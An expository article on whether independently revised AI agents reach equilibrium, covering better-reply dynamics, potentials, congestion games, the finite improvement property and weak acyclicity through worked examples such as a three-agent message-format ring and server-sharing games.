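# Whether independently updating AI agents settle into equilibrium: weak acyclicity and the order of updates

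## Agents that revise their policies one by one: the basic picture

In better-reply dynamics, several decision-makers take turns changing what they do, and each change raises the payoff of whoever makes it, given what the others are doing at the time. Game theorists have studied this process since the 1990s, in settings such as traffic congestion and internet routing. It also describes AI agents that different teams or firms maintain separately, when each team revises its own agent to do better against the others' current behavior. One agent's revision changes the conditions for the rest, which can give another team a reason to revise. Whether the process eventually stops or continues forever depends on how the agents' payoffs are related and on who revises when.

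An agent's policy can change in several ways. A developer can retrain the model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding agent into a reward signal, adjusts the model's weights and releases a new version as often as every five hours. An operator can rewrite the prompt. An agent's behaviour can also change during use while its weights stay the same. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of markets in which a language model set prices for a seller. In one set-up, every 25 periods the model received a summary of past trading along with its own earlier notes, and used them to produce a new probability distribution over prices.

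Online marketplaces already bring such agents together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "federated governance" for several organisations each governing their own agents inside one environment with common rules. Their examples include retailers' pricing systems that respond to competitors' live prices many times a day. They found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. But agents in the same market affect one another even if nobody designed them to.

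Reid and colleagues also sketch how such a coupling could fail to settle. Suppose many shopping agents move to the cheapest provider of a service. The provider raises its price in response to the surge in demand, the agents move to whichever provider is now cheapest, and that provider raises its price too. The agents keep switching even though each step is a reasonable response to the situation at that moment.

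### Games and the improvement graph

A game consists of a list of agents, the policies open to each of them, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of policies. An agent (a "player" in textbooks) is one separately revised AI system. Its policy (a "strategy" in textbooks) is the rule of behaviour it currently runs, for instance a set of weights together with a prompt. A profile lists the current policy of every agent. For $n$ agents the profile is $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, and $s_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all agents except $i$. The payoff $u_i(s)$ is a number that measures how well profile $s$ serves agent $i$'s objective, such as profit or the share of tasks it completes.

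A better reply for agent $i$ is a policy $s_i'$ that pays the agent more than its present one while the others stay as they are:

$$u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) > u_i(s_i, s_{-i}).$$

A best reply is a policy that gives the agent its highest possible payoff against $s_{-i}$. An agent with many policies can improve without reaching a best reply. For example, a seller might raise its profit by cutting its price slightly, when halving the price would have raised profit the most. An improvement must strictly increase the agent's payoff, so switching between two equally good policies does not count.

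A profile in which no agent has a better reply is a pure Nash equilibrium, or "equilibrium" for short.

These definitions let us represent the process as a graph. Each profile is a point, and an arrow runs from one profile to another whenever a single agent can get from the first to the second by changing its own policy and gains by doing so. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, calls this the improvement graph. An improvement path is a sequence of profiles that follows the arrows, with one agent at a time switching to a better reply. The equilibria are exactly the points that no arrow leaves, because an outgoing arrow means that some agent has a better reply.

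If each of $n$ agents has $k$ policies, the graph has $k^n$ profiles, so ten agents with ten policies each give ten billion profiles. The graph of a real system is therefore too large to draw. It is still useful because a fact about the payoffs can sometimes establish a fact about every route through the graph without listing them.

Some graphs have no resting point. In rock-paper-scissors, the loser of any round has a better reply, and after a tie both players do. More surprisingly, games of pure coordination can also lack a resting point. *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2016) studies agents that each choose a colour and earn one unit for each incoming link from an agent that chose the same colour. An equilibrium always exists if all the links run in both directions, but may not if some run only one way. Deciding whether a given network has an equilibrium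 is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

The better-reply picture is also an idealisation, in which each agent responds only to what the others are doing now. Bichler and colleagues point out that neither kind of pricing agent in their markets fits this exactly. Standard learning algorithms respond to payoff statistics accumulated over many periods, while a language model may pass up a profitable price cut because it predicts that the rival will cut too. How close a language model comes to the idealisation depends partly on its instructions. According to *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), most models can follow an explicit prompt to play the best response to a stated objective, yet in the study's two games the agents tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity. Better-reply revision is thus a baseline for such agents. If simple improvers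 cannot settle in some game, more elaborate learners need some further feature to do so.

### What it means to settle

A group of agents settles when its profile reaches an equilibrium and stays there. If payoffs do not change and agents revise only when they gain by it, a group that reaches an equilibrium will stay there. Such a process can stop only at an equilibrium, because at any other profile some agent can still gain by revising. Roth (2017) notes this for best replies in *When do Best Response Dynamics Converge?* The remaining question is whether the process stops.

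Agents have settled when their policies stop changing, but their behaviour can still vary. A language model samples its words, so it can answer the same message differently even when its weights and prompt stay the same. Settling also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Sellers' agents can all settle on a high price, for example, which leaves customers paying more.

In a mixed equilibrium, each agent chooses its policy at random, independently of the others, and no agent can raise its expected payoff by changing its own probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players choose each action a third of the time. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise, so the existence of a mixed equilibrium is no evidence that better-reply revision will stop. Agents that actually randomise in such an equilibrium would keep switching policies indefinitely.

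Convergence of long-run averages is even easier to mistake for settling, because so many results about learning algorithms take that form. The usual measure in these results is regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by always playing the best single action, chosen in hindsight. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives the standard theorem that the players have no regret exactly when the frequencies of the action pairs they played form a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a distribution over action pairs from which no player would gain by committing beforehand to one fixed action.

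Play can meet that condition without ever settling. Suppose two players repeat a version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties give both a large negative payoff. One plays scissors while the other plays paper, and they swap actions every round. Each player wins every other round and averages 0. Playing rock throughout would also have averaged 0, and playing either of the other actions throughout would have done much worse, so neither player has any regret. The distribution of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, yet both players change their action every round and the loser always has a better reply.

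Researchers on learning in games distinguish average-iterate convergence, in which the average of play over time approaches an equilibrium, from last-iterate convergence, in which the current profile does. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, value last-iterate convergence because it reflects the decisions learners actually make from day to day, and they observe that it is usually considerably harder to achieve. Settling is a strict form of last-iterate convergence in which the profile must reach an equilibrium, not just approach one. This is usually the relevant standard for someone who runs one of the agents, since they can't run an average of incompatible configurations.

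### The format ring

A small example, adapted from the cyclic coordination games that *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Apt and Simon, 2012) analyses, shows how agents with simple and largely compatible interests can fail to settle. Three agents pass work around a ring, with agent 1 sending messages to agent 2, agent 2 to agent 3, and agent 3 back to agent 1. Each agent uses one of two message formats. The default format, 0, works with anything and gives a payoff of 0. The richer format, t, gives a payoff of 1 if the agent's predecessor also uses t. If the predecessor uses 0, the payoff from t is −1, because the agent takes on the overhead of the richer format without the benefit.

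Real agents face format changes like this. A2A, a protocol for exchanging messages between AI agents from different makers, changed its message structure in version 1.0, which affected every existing parser. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, describes fleets of agents that run old and new versions side by side during the migration. The JavaScript toolkit for the new version reached general release four months after the specification froze. The toolkits have a compatibility mode that makes a mismatch less harmful, but the ring has no equivalent.

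Each agent in the ring does best by copying its predecessor. If the predecessor uses t, using t yields 1 and using 0 yields 0. If the predecessor uses 0, using t yields −1 and using 0 yields 0. A profile is therefore an equilibrium only if every agent matches the one before it, which leaves 000 and ttt (the characters give the formats of agents 1, 2 and 3 in order). Both equilibria are strict, since an agent that deviates alone would drop from 0 to −1 at 000 and from 1 to 0 at ttt. All three agents do better at ttt than at 000.

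With two formats and three agents there are eight profiles. The six mixed ones each have two arrows leading out:

| Profile | Payoffs to agents 1, 2, 3 | Move into equilibrium | Move round the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0, 0 | already there | none |
| ttt | 1, 1, 1 | already there | none |
| t00 | −1, 0, 0 | agent 1 drops t → 000 | agent 2 adopts t → tt0 |
| tt0 | −1, 1, 0 | agent 3 adopts t → ttt | agent 1 drops t → 0t0 |
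| 0t0 | 0, −1, 0 | agent 2 drops t → 000 | agent 3 adopts t → 0tt |
| 0tt | 0, −1, 1 | agent 1 adopts t → ttt | agent 2 drops t → 00t |
| 00t | 0, 0, −1 | agent 3 drops t → 000 | agent 1 adopts t → t0t |
| t0t | 1, 0, −1 | agent 2 adopts t → ttt | agent 3 drops t → t00 |

Suppose agent 1's team has just introduced the richer format, t, so the profile is t00. Agent 2 now receives messages in format t and gains by adopting it, which gives tt0. Agent 1 still receives format 0 from agent 3 and loses 1 as long as it keeps t, so it switches back, which gives 0t0. Agent 2 is now the only user of t. Two more moves make agent 3 the only user, and another two return the profile to t00. The profile has then passed through all six mixed combinations, and each move raised the payoff of the agent that made it by exactly 1.

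The gains do not accumulate because each agent responds to its predecessor without considering the effect on its successor. When agent 1 drops t at tt0, its payoff rises from −1 to 0, but the payoff of agent 2, which had matched it, falls from 1 to −1. The sum of the three payoffs alternates between −1 and 0 throughout the loop. Each agent therefore averages −1/6, less than the 0 it would have earned by always keeping the default format, so the loop does not meet even the lenient condition of no regret.

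The circulation can also occur without the penalty of −1. Apt and colleagues describe it in a ring where an agent earns 1 for matching its predecessor on either of two colours and 0 for a mismatch. A pair of improving moves shifts the odd colour one place along, and the pair can repeat without end.

Yet the ring is never more than one revision away from equilibrium. At each of the six mixed profiles, exactly two agents can improve by switching, and one of those switches brings the ring to equilibrium. When only one agent uses t, the ring settles if that agent gives it up; when two use it, the ring settles if the third adopts it. The other agent's switch is just as profitable to the agent that makes it, but it continues the loop. Because there are only two formats, an agent that revises has no choice about what to switch to, so at each step the payoffs determine everything except which of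 the two agents revises first.

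## The finite improvement property: when any one-at-a-time order works

In the format ring, whether the agents settle depends on who revises first. In some other games, every improvement path ends, whichever agent moves at each step and whichever better reply it picks. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined this as the finite improvement property in *Potential Games* (1996). Since a path can end only at an equilibrium, every game with the property has at least one. Agents that revise one at a time will reach an equilibrium, as long as somebody who can improve eventually does. Their teams don't have to agree on turns or find the best policies, only better ones.

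A finite game has the finite improvement property exactly when its improvement graph has no loops. Agents can go round a loop forever. Without loops, no path visits a profile twice, so every path must end because there are only finitely many profiles.

### Potentials

The usual way to rule out loops is to find a potential, a number attached to each profile that rises with every improving move. A loop would return the agents to the same profile with a higher number, which is impossible.

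The converse also holds: every finite game with the finite improvement property has a potential. Milchtaich proves this with the following construction:

$$P(s) = -(\text{number of moves in the longest improvement path from } s).$$

The longest path has finite length because no path repeats a profile. Suppose an improving move leads from $s$ to $s'$, and the longest path from $s'$ has $m$ moves. Adding this move to the start of that path gives a path from $s$ with $m+1$ moves. So $P(s) \le -(m+1) < -m = P(s')$, which means the move raises the potential. The potential reaches its maximum of 0 exactly at the equilibria.

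*Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) uses a different count, the number of profiles from which some improvement path leads to $s$. This count also rises from $s$ to $s'$, because any profile that leads to $s$ also leads to $s'$, and $s'$ can't lead back to $s$. Both constructions require searching the whole improvement graph, so they are of little use for checking a large system. In practice, one looks for a potential in the payoff formula.

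Monderer and Shapley called a number of this kind a generalized ordinal potential. Only its direction matters: it must rise whenever the mover gains. An ordinal potential must in addition fall when the mover loses and stay level when the mover is indifferent. An exact potential $\phi$ changes by precisely the mover's gain:

$$\phi(s_i', s_{-i}) - \phi(s) = u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - u_i(s).$$

Monderer and Shapley also proved a test for exact potentials, which is the starting point of *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011). A game has an exact potential if and only if the movers' gains and losses sum to zero over every sequence of one-agent switches that returns to its first profile without repeating another on the way. In the format ring, each of the loop's six moves gains the mover 1, so the sum is 6 and no exact potential exists. No ordinal potential exists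 either, because all six moves are improvements.

Roth gives an example of a game with an ordinal potential that isn't exact. Agents place jobs of different sizes on identical machines, and each agent's cost is the total load on its machine. The potential is half the sum of the squared loads. Because agents are minimizing costs, it falls with every improving move instead of rising. The drop equals the mover's saving multiplied by the size of its job, so if an agent with a job of size 3 cuts its cost by 2, the potential falls by 6.

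### Three agents and two servers

The best-known games with an exact potential are congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. Each agent chooses a set of resources, such as servers or network links. The cost of a resource depends only on how many agents use it, and an agent's total cost is the sum of the costs of its resources.

Three agents each send their work to server A or server B, and the delay on a server equals its number of users. With all three on A, each waits 3. If one moves to B, it waits 1, and the two on A wait 2. The agents have now settled, because either agent on A would still wait 2 if it moved to B, and the agent on B would wait 3 if it went back. Six of the eight profiles split the agents two to one, and all six are equilibria.

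Rosenthal's potential adds up, for each resource, its cost with one user, with two users and so on up to its present number:

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_r \sum_{j=1}^{n_r(s)} d_r(j),$$

where $n_r(s)$ is the number of agents on resource $r$ and $d_r(j)$ is its cost with $j$ users. With everyone on A, the potential is $1 + 2 + 3 = 6$. With a two-to-one split it is $(1+2) + 1 = 4$. A single move accounts for the drop. The agent that leaves A removes the last term of A's sum, 3, which is the delay it had there. It adds a term of 1 to B's sum, which is its new delay. The potential falls by 2, exactly the time the agent saves. The same cancellation works for any number of agents and resources and any cost functions, so every congestion game has the finite improvement property.

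The potential doesn't measure how well the group is doing. Total delay falls from 9 to 5, because the mover saves 2 and the two agents left on A save 1 each, but the potential falls only by the mover's 2. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, remark that Rosenthal's function has no intuitive reading as social welfare. The argument also holds only if the agents move one at a time. Otherwise, all three could leave A together and meet again on B.

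### Which shared settings have the property

The simplest case is a team with identical payoffs, where the common payoff is an exact potential. Suppose the operators of the format ring scored every agent on the sum of the three payoffs. The sum is 0 when no agent uses t, −1 when one does, 0 when two do and 3 when all do. At tt0, dropping t would now lower agent 1's payoff, so the loop can no longer occur. Every improvement path ends at 000 or ttt within two moves.

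Agents can also have different payoffs, provided that each link gives the same payoff to both agents it connects. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) studies games of this kind, in which an agent's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from its links. Adding up the payoffs from all links, with each link counted once, gives an exact potential, because an agent's switch affects only its own links. The format ring lacks the finite improvement property because each of its links gives a payoff to only one of the two agents.

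Congestion games cover many cases in which agents compete for capacity. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing* (2025), 18 language-model agents repeatedly choose routes through a network where the delay on each link depends on how many agents use it. This is a potential game, so the agents would settle if they gave best replies one at a time.

Other models of shared computing look similar but need a separate argument. *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026) treats the users of a language-model service as players in a congestion game, where heavier total use raises everyone's cost. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists and that the equilibrium level of congestion is unique. But its users choose how much computing to demand, not which resources to use, so Rosenthal's proof doesn't directly apply. The existence of an equilibrium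 also doesn't establish that users would reach it by revising their choices step by step.

Congestion games can lack the finite improvement property when sharing affects some agents more than others. Milchtaich's 1996 paper covers games of this kind in which each agent picks one option and its payoff from that option never rises as more agents share it. The property always holds with two options, but with three, even two agents can loop. Suppose agent 1 gets 3 for having server 1 to itself and 0 for sharing it, and gets 2 on server 2 and 1 on server 3 whether it shares them or not. Agent 2 has the same payoffs with servers 1 and 2 swapped. Agent 1 starts on server 3 and agent 2 on server 2. Agent 1 joins agent 2 on server 2, and agent 2 moves to server 3. Agent 1 then moves to the free server 1, agent 2 joins it there, and agent 1 moves to server 3. When agent 2 goes back to server 2, both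 are where they started, and every move has raised the mover's payoff.

This loop occurs only because the agents sometimes choose a better reply that isn't the best one. In the first move, agent 1 goes to server 2 for a payoff of 2, although server 1 is free and would give it 3. If it took server 1, both agents would have their favourite server and neither would move again. Milchtaich proves that two agents who always choose best replies can't loop in such games, though three can. A game has the finite best-reply property if every path of best-reply improvements ends. This is weaker than the finite improvement property. A developer who tries a handful of prompts and deploys the most successful one has found a better reply but perhaps not a best one, and in that case only the finite improvement property guarantees that the agents settle.

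Differences in how much load agents create can cause more serious problems. Roth's machines still have the finite improvement property when jobs are unequal, but *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* shows that in networks where agents route different amounts of traffic, an equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. The property is rare among games in general. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) cites a result by Wiese and Heinrich that, with random payoffs, the share of games in which best replies converge goes to zero as the number of agents or policies grows.

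### How long the agents may take

In a game with the finite improvement property, every improvement path ends, but it may be extremely long. Computer scientists study this through a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial local search. The goal in a PLS problem is to find a solution that no small change improves, and one can quickly check whether a given solution has an improving change. A problem in the class is PLS-complete if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete.

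They also found a more direct obstacle for agents that improve step by step. Some congestion games have starting profiles from which every sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long in the size of the game, even if a coordinator with perfect foresight chooses the moves.

*Compensation Design* (2026) constructs a game with $n$ agents and an improvement path whose length grows at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$. A path of $2^{20}$ moves, about a million, would take roughly 600 years at one move every five hours, the fastest that Cursor releases revisions of its coding agent.

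This can happen even when all agents have identical payoffs. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which agents divide themselves into two camps and each earns the total weight of the links between the camps. Two additional agents could earn everyone a large reward by both choosing a certain action, but neither gains by choosing it alone. From some starting profiles, the agents make exponentially many best replies as they improve the division, and they never get the reward.

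Allowing agents to randomise doesn't make equilibria easy to compute either. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan showed in September 2026 that finding a mixed equilibrium is complete for the related complexity class CLS, both in network congestion games with linear delays and in coordination games with two actions per agent. They regard this as strong evidence that no fast method exists.

These are worst cases, and agents converge quickly in some common settings. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) notes that better and best replies converge in polynomial time when each agent uses a single resource, as in the server example. In that example, if $n$ agents each choose one server and delay equals the number of users, the potential is at most $n(n+1)/2$ and falls by at least 1 with every move, so a hundred agents settle within 5,050 moves.

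Agents can also save time by ignoring small gains. *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games*, by Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues, analyses dynamics in which an agent moves only if it cuts its cost by more than a set percentage. The paper cites congestion games in which every approximate equilibrium, where no such move remains, is exponentially many moves away from some starting points. But total cost comes close to that of the worst equilibrium, or falls below it, within a polynomial number of moves if each agent gets regular chances to move and one more user multiplies a resource's cost by at most a fixed factor. Without the threshold, exact best replies can fail to lower total cost this quickly.

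Giannakopoulos (2023), in *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games*, gives a reason to expect the slow cases to be uncommon. He adds independent random noise to the resource costs and lets an agent move only if the move reduces its cost by a factor of more than $1+\varepsilon$. The expected number of moves is polynomial in the size of the game and in $1/\varepsilon$, for any starting profile and any order of moves. The bound is weaker when the noise is more concentrated. The slow examples thus depend on finely tuned costs. A team that redeploys only for gains above, say, 5 per cent should rarely meet one if the costs in its setting vary independently.

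### Where the path ends

The finite improvement property guarantees an equilibrium, but it may be a poor one. In the format ring with shared scores, 000 remains an equilibrium with a total payoff of 0, although ttt would give 3. The order of revision can still determine which equilibrium the agents reach. From t00, they end at 000 if agent 1 moves first. If agent 2 moves first, agent 3 then adopts t too, and they end at ttt.

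For games with costs, the standard measure of the damage is the price of anarchy, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In the server example it is 1, since every equilibrium has the minimum total delay of 5. It can be far higher when costs rise steeply, reaching $d^{\Omega(d)}$ for polynomial costs of degree $d$. Anagnostides and colleagues show that this lower bound holds even for equilibria that survive small random mistakes by the agents.

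### Small changes in payoffs

A small change in payoffs can destroy the property. Suppose that each agent in the server example has an extra delay of $\theta = 0.1$ when its predecessor is on the other server, because it has to fetch the predecessor's output over the network. As in the format ring, agent 3 precedes agent 1. Start with agent 1 on A and the others on B (ABB). Agent 2 waits 2 on either server, but it saves $\theta$ by joining agent 1 on A. Agent 1 then saves $\theta$ by joining its own predecessor, agent 3, on B. The agents go through ABB, AAB, BAB, BAA, BBA and ABA and then return to ABB. Exactly one agent can improve at each of these profiles, so no order of updates lets them leave this cycle. When all three share a server, each gains by leaving. The game therefore has no equilibrium, and the same is true for any positive $\theta$ below 2.

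The original game was vulnerable to small changes because agents on the crowded server were exactly indifferent between staying and leaving. Candogan and colleagues point out that if no agent is ever indifferent, small enough changes don't alter the improvement graph. How small they must be depends on the smallest gain in the game.

Le Roux (2014), in *On terminating improvement in two-player games*, observes that many games have the finite improvement property only "by chance", since changing a single payoff can ruin it. He asks which two-player games keep it whatever the players' preferences over the outcomes. They are the games in which, for any two policies per player, at least two of the four resulting profiles differ in only one player's policy and produce the same outcome. A designer who controls the outcomes could use this condition to ensure settling without knowing what either agent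 wants, but it is so restrictive that few practical systems will meet it.

Candogan and colleagues prove a more general guarantee for games that are close to an exact potential game. They define the distance $\delta$ between two games as the largest amount by which the mover's gain from the same one-agent switch differs between them. They show that if the next agent to revise is random, and every agent always has some chance of being next, then after a finite time play remains among profiles where no agent can gain more than $\delta h$ by switching alone, where $h$ is the number of profiles.

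The proof uses the zero-sum test for exact potentials. If play never stops, it eventually keeps returning to the same profiles, so each move from then on belongs to a loop of $N \le h$ improving moves. In the nearby potential game, the gains around that loop add up to zero. Each gain differs by at most $\delta$ between the two games, so the gains in the original game add up to at most $N\delta$. Since they are all positive, each is at most $N\delta \le \delta h$.

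In the altered server game, $\delta = 0.1$ and $h = 8$, so the agents end up at profiles where none can gain more than 0.8. This rules out profiles where all three share a server, because an agent that leaves would gain 1.9. The agents never stop moving, but they stay split two to one and none has a cost above 2.1, which an operator may find tolerable.

The bound weakens quickly as games grow, because $h$ rises exponentially with the number of agents. In a large game, $\delta$ would have to be tiny for $\delta h$ to be useful, unless all loops are known to be short. Finding the closest potential game is a convex optimisation problem, which computers generally solve well, but the problem has a constraint for every possible one-agent switch and so grows with the improvement graph. For the format ring, $\delta$ is 1 and the bound is 8, which is uninformative because no agent there can gain more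 than 1.

It also matters that the nearby game has an exact potential. Candogan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a game in which agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 the column:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

For a small positive $\theta$, every improvement path ends at (B, B). If agent 1's payoff at (B, B) changes from $\theta$ to $-\theta$, agent 1 prefers to leave, and the agents cycle through all four profiles with gains of up to 2. The original game has the finite improvement property, but the gains and losses around its four profiles add up to $4 - \theta$ instead of zero, so the game is far from every exact potential game. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit on the effect of a small change in payoffs.

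## Weak acyclicity: equilibrium can always be reached, but need not be

The format ring can loop forever, yet it is always one revision away from an equilibrium. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, at least one improvement path leads to an equilibrium. The finite improvement property is stronger because it requires every improvement path to end. Longer rings with more formats are also weakly acyclic. Apt and Simon prove this by having agents with negative payoffs switch to the default format one at a time. No agent has to switch more than once, so a ring of $n$ agents can reach equilibrium in at most $n$ moves.

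The idea goes back to *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993). In a weakly acyclic game, agents that revise one at a time in random order eventually reach an equilibrium with probability 1, provided every possible improving move always has at least some fixed positive chance of being next. If an equilibrium is never more than $L$ moves away, the agents always have at least some fixed probability $p > 0$ of reaching one within the next $L$ moves. The chance that they are still unsettled after $mL$ moves is then at most $(1-p)^m$, which shrinks to zero as $m$ grows. Milchtaich gave this argument for best replies in his 1996 paper. In the format ring, $L$ is 1, and if a coin toss decides which of the two dissatisfied agents moves, the ring has less than one chance in a thousand of still looping after ten moves.

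### Games with an equilibrium that agents may never reach

A weakly acyclic game must have an equilibrium, but a game can have an equilibrium without being weakly acyclic. Suppose a crawler collects data from a website by one of two routes, and the website's own agent can guard one route at a time. Either agent can instead propose a licence, which works only if both choose it. The crawler chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

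| | Guard A | Guard B | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, −2 |
| Route B | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Licence | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only equilibrium is for both agents to choose the licence. If neither has proposed it, neither ever will, because proposing it alone would leave either of them worse off than losing. A blocked crawler gains by changing routes, and the website's agent then gains by moving its guard, so the four profiles without a proposal form a loop with no exit. In four more of the nine profiles, just one agent proposes the licence, and the outcome depends on who moves next. The other agent can gain by accepting, which brings them to the equilibrium, or the proposer can gain by giving up, which puts them in the loop.

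This loop is an example of a sink equilibrium, a set of profiles in which improving moves can take the agents from any profile to any other but never out of the set. Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009), in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink equilibria*, credit the concept to Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, and note that an ordinary equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with a single profile. In a finite game, agents that revise in random order are certain to end up in some sink equilibrium. A game is therefore weakly acyclic exactly when all its sink equilibria are single profiles, as *Preference graphs* (2025) observes for best replies. The altered server game, in which agents also wanted to be near their predecessors, is not weakly acyclic and has no ordinary equilibrium at all, because its only sink equilibrium is the loop of six profiles.

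### Weak potentials

A potential rises with every improving move. A weak potential only has to rise with at least one improving move at every profile that isn't an equilibrium. Milchtaich (2026) shows that a finite game is weakly acyclic if and only if it has a weak potential.

For one direction of the proof, suppose the game is weakly acyclic and define

$$P(s) = -(\text{number of moves in the shortest improvement path from } s \text{ to an equilibrium}).$$

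Weak acyclicity ensures that such a path exists. If $s$ is not an equilibrium, the first move along a shortest path leaves one fewer move to go, so it raises $P$ by 1. Conversely, if a weak potential exists, we can start anywhere and keep choosing improving moves that raise it. This path can't loop, because the potential rises with every move, so it must end at an equilibrium.

The construction is similar to the one for games with the finite improvement property, but it uses the shortest path instead of the longest. In the format ring, $P$ is 0 at 000 and ttt and −1 at the six mixed profiles. $P$ stays at −1 throughout the loop.

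In a variant of the ring, format t relies on a converter that can serve only two agents. If all three use t, the converter fails and each gets −1. The profile ttt is now the worst, and 000 is the only equilibrium. The old loop remains because it never has more than two users of t, but it has fewer exits. At tt0, agent 3 no longer gains by adopting t, so the only improving move is for agent 1 to drop it. The shortest path to 000 takes as many moves as there are users of t, so $P$ is minus the number of users. It rises whenever an agent drops t and falls whenever one adopts it, so it alternates between −1 and −2 around the loop. The improvement graph has the same shape as that of an example in Milchtaich (2017), *Priority Rules, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games*.

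Allowing only the moves that raise a weak potential also prevents loops. Milchtaich calls a restriction on moves a priority rule if it leaves at least one move at every profile that isn't an equilibrium. A game is weakly acyclic exactly when some priority rule prevents all loops. With the converter, forbidding agents to adopt t is enough, since some agent using t can always gain by dropping it. A priority rule may restrict which policies agents switch to as well as who moves, so it can involve more than taking turns.

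### When best replies loop and smaller gains lead out

One might expect agents that always choose their best reply to settle more readily than agents that accept any improvement. Milchtaich's two-agent server game in the previous section behaved that way. The opposite can also happen, as in this game from Apt and Simon, where agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 the column:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
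| U | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| V | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| W | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

If the agents start at (U, X), agent 1 has its highest payoff, 1, so only agent 2 can improve. Its only better reply is Y, which raises its payoff from 0 to 1. At (U, Y), agent 2 cannot improve, and agent 1 gains 1 by moving to V. At (V, Y), agent 2 gets 0 and has two better replies, X for a payoff of 2 and Z for a payoff of 1. If it chooses X, the best reply, agent 1's payoff drops to 0, and agent 1 gains 1 by moving back to U, which returns the agents to (U, X). This is the only path of best replies from (U, X), so agents that always choose best replies will loop forever from there.

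If agent 2 settles for Z instead, agent 1 gets 0 at (V, Z) and can move to W for 1. The resulting profile, (W, Z), is an equilibrium because agent 1 has its best row and agent 2 gets 0 from every column. This path requires agent 1 to move at (V, Z), because agent 2 could also gain by moving to X, which would restart the loop. The game is weakly acyclic for better replies but not for best replies.

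Always choosing the best reply, rather than any reply that improves an agent's payoff, can leave both agents much worse off. *A Sufficient Condition for Weakly Acyclic games with Applications* (Zhao and Chai, 2024) adds a third option to matching pennies, a two-player game in which one player wants to match the other's choice of heads or tails and the other wants to differ. The winner gets 2 and the loser 0, but if both take the third option, each gets 3. Players who always choose their best reply keep alternating between heads and tails, and each averages 1. But when the first player is losing, it could also raise its payoff to 1/2 or 1 by switching to the third option. The second player's best reply would then be to join it, and both would get 3. Better replies don't help in the crawler example because the licence offers no such intermediate gain.

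The finite improvement property implies the finite best-reply property, which implies weak acyclicity for best replies. That implies weak acyclicity for better replies, because every best-reply path is also a better-reply path. Weak acyclicity for better replies implies that an equilibrium exists. None of these implications holds in reverse. *Preference graphs* states the implication between the two kinds of weak acyclicity backwards, but its own example, a game that is weakly acyclic only for better replies, agrees with the order given here.

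Definitions also differ over ties, which can affect whether a game counts as weakly acyclic. Young's graph includes switches between equally good best replies, so switching can stop only at a strict equilibrium, where every agent would lose by switching. The game of three agents and two servers has no strict equilibrium, since agents on the crowded server wait 2 whether they stay or switch. It therefore isn't weakly acyclic in Young's sense, even though it has the finite improvement property. The two definitions agree for best replies if no agent is ever indifferent between policies. Here, as before, switches between equally good policies don't count.

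### One equilibrium in every subgame

Several conditions guarantee weak acyclicity, so it can be established without searching the improvement graph. Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira (2013) prove in *On the structure of weakly acyclic games* that a game is weakly acyclic if every subgame has exactly one equilibrium. A subgame here is the game that results from restricting each agent to a subset of its policies. The ring with the converter meets this condition. For example, if agent 3 can use only t, the only equilibrium is t0t, and if agent 3 can use only 0, the only equilibrium is 000.

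We can prove that the condition works for better replies by induction on the number of agents. A single agent moves to its best policy. With more agents, suppose the game had a sink equilibrium $S$ containing several profiles. The subgame made up of all the policies that agents use somewhere in $S$ has one equilibrium, $e$. In some profile of $S$, agent 1 uses the policy it has in $e$. If agent 1 keeps that policy while the others revise within the subgame, the others are playing a game with fewer agents whose only equilibrium is $e$, so by induction some improvement path takes them to it. No improving move leaves $S$, so $e$ must belong to $S$. But every profile in $S$ has an improving move to another profile in $S$, while $e$ has no improving move within the subgame, so $S$ can't exist. The theorem also holds for best replies.

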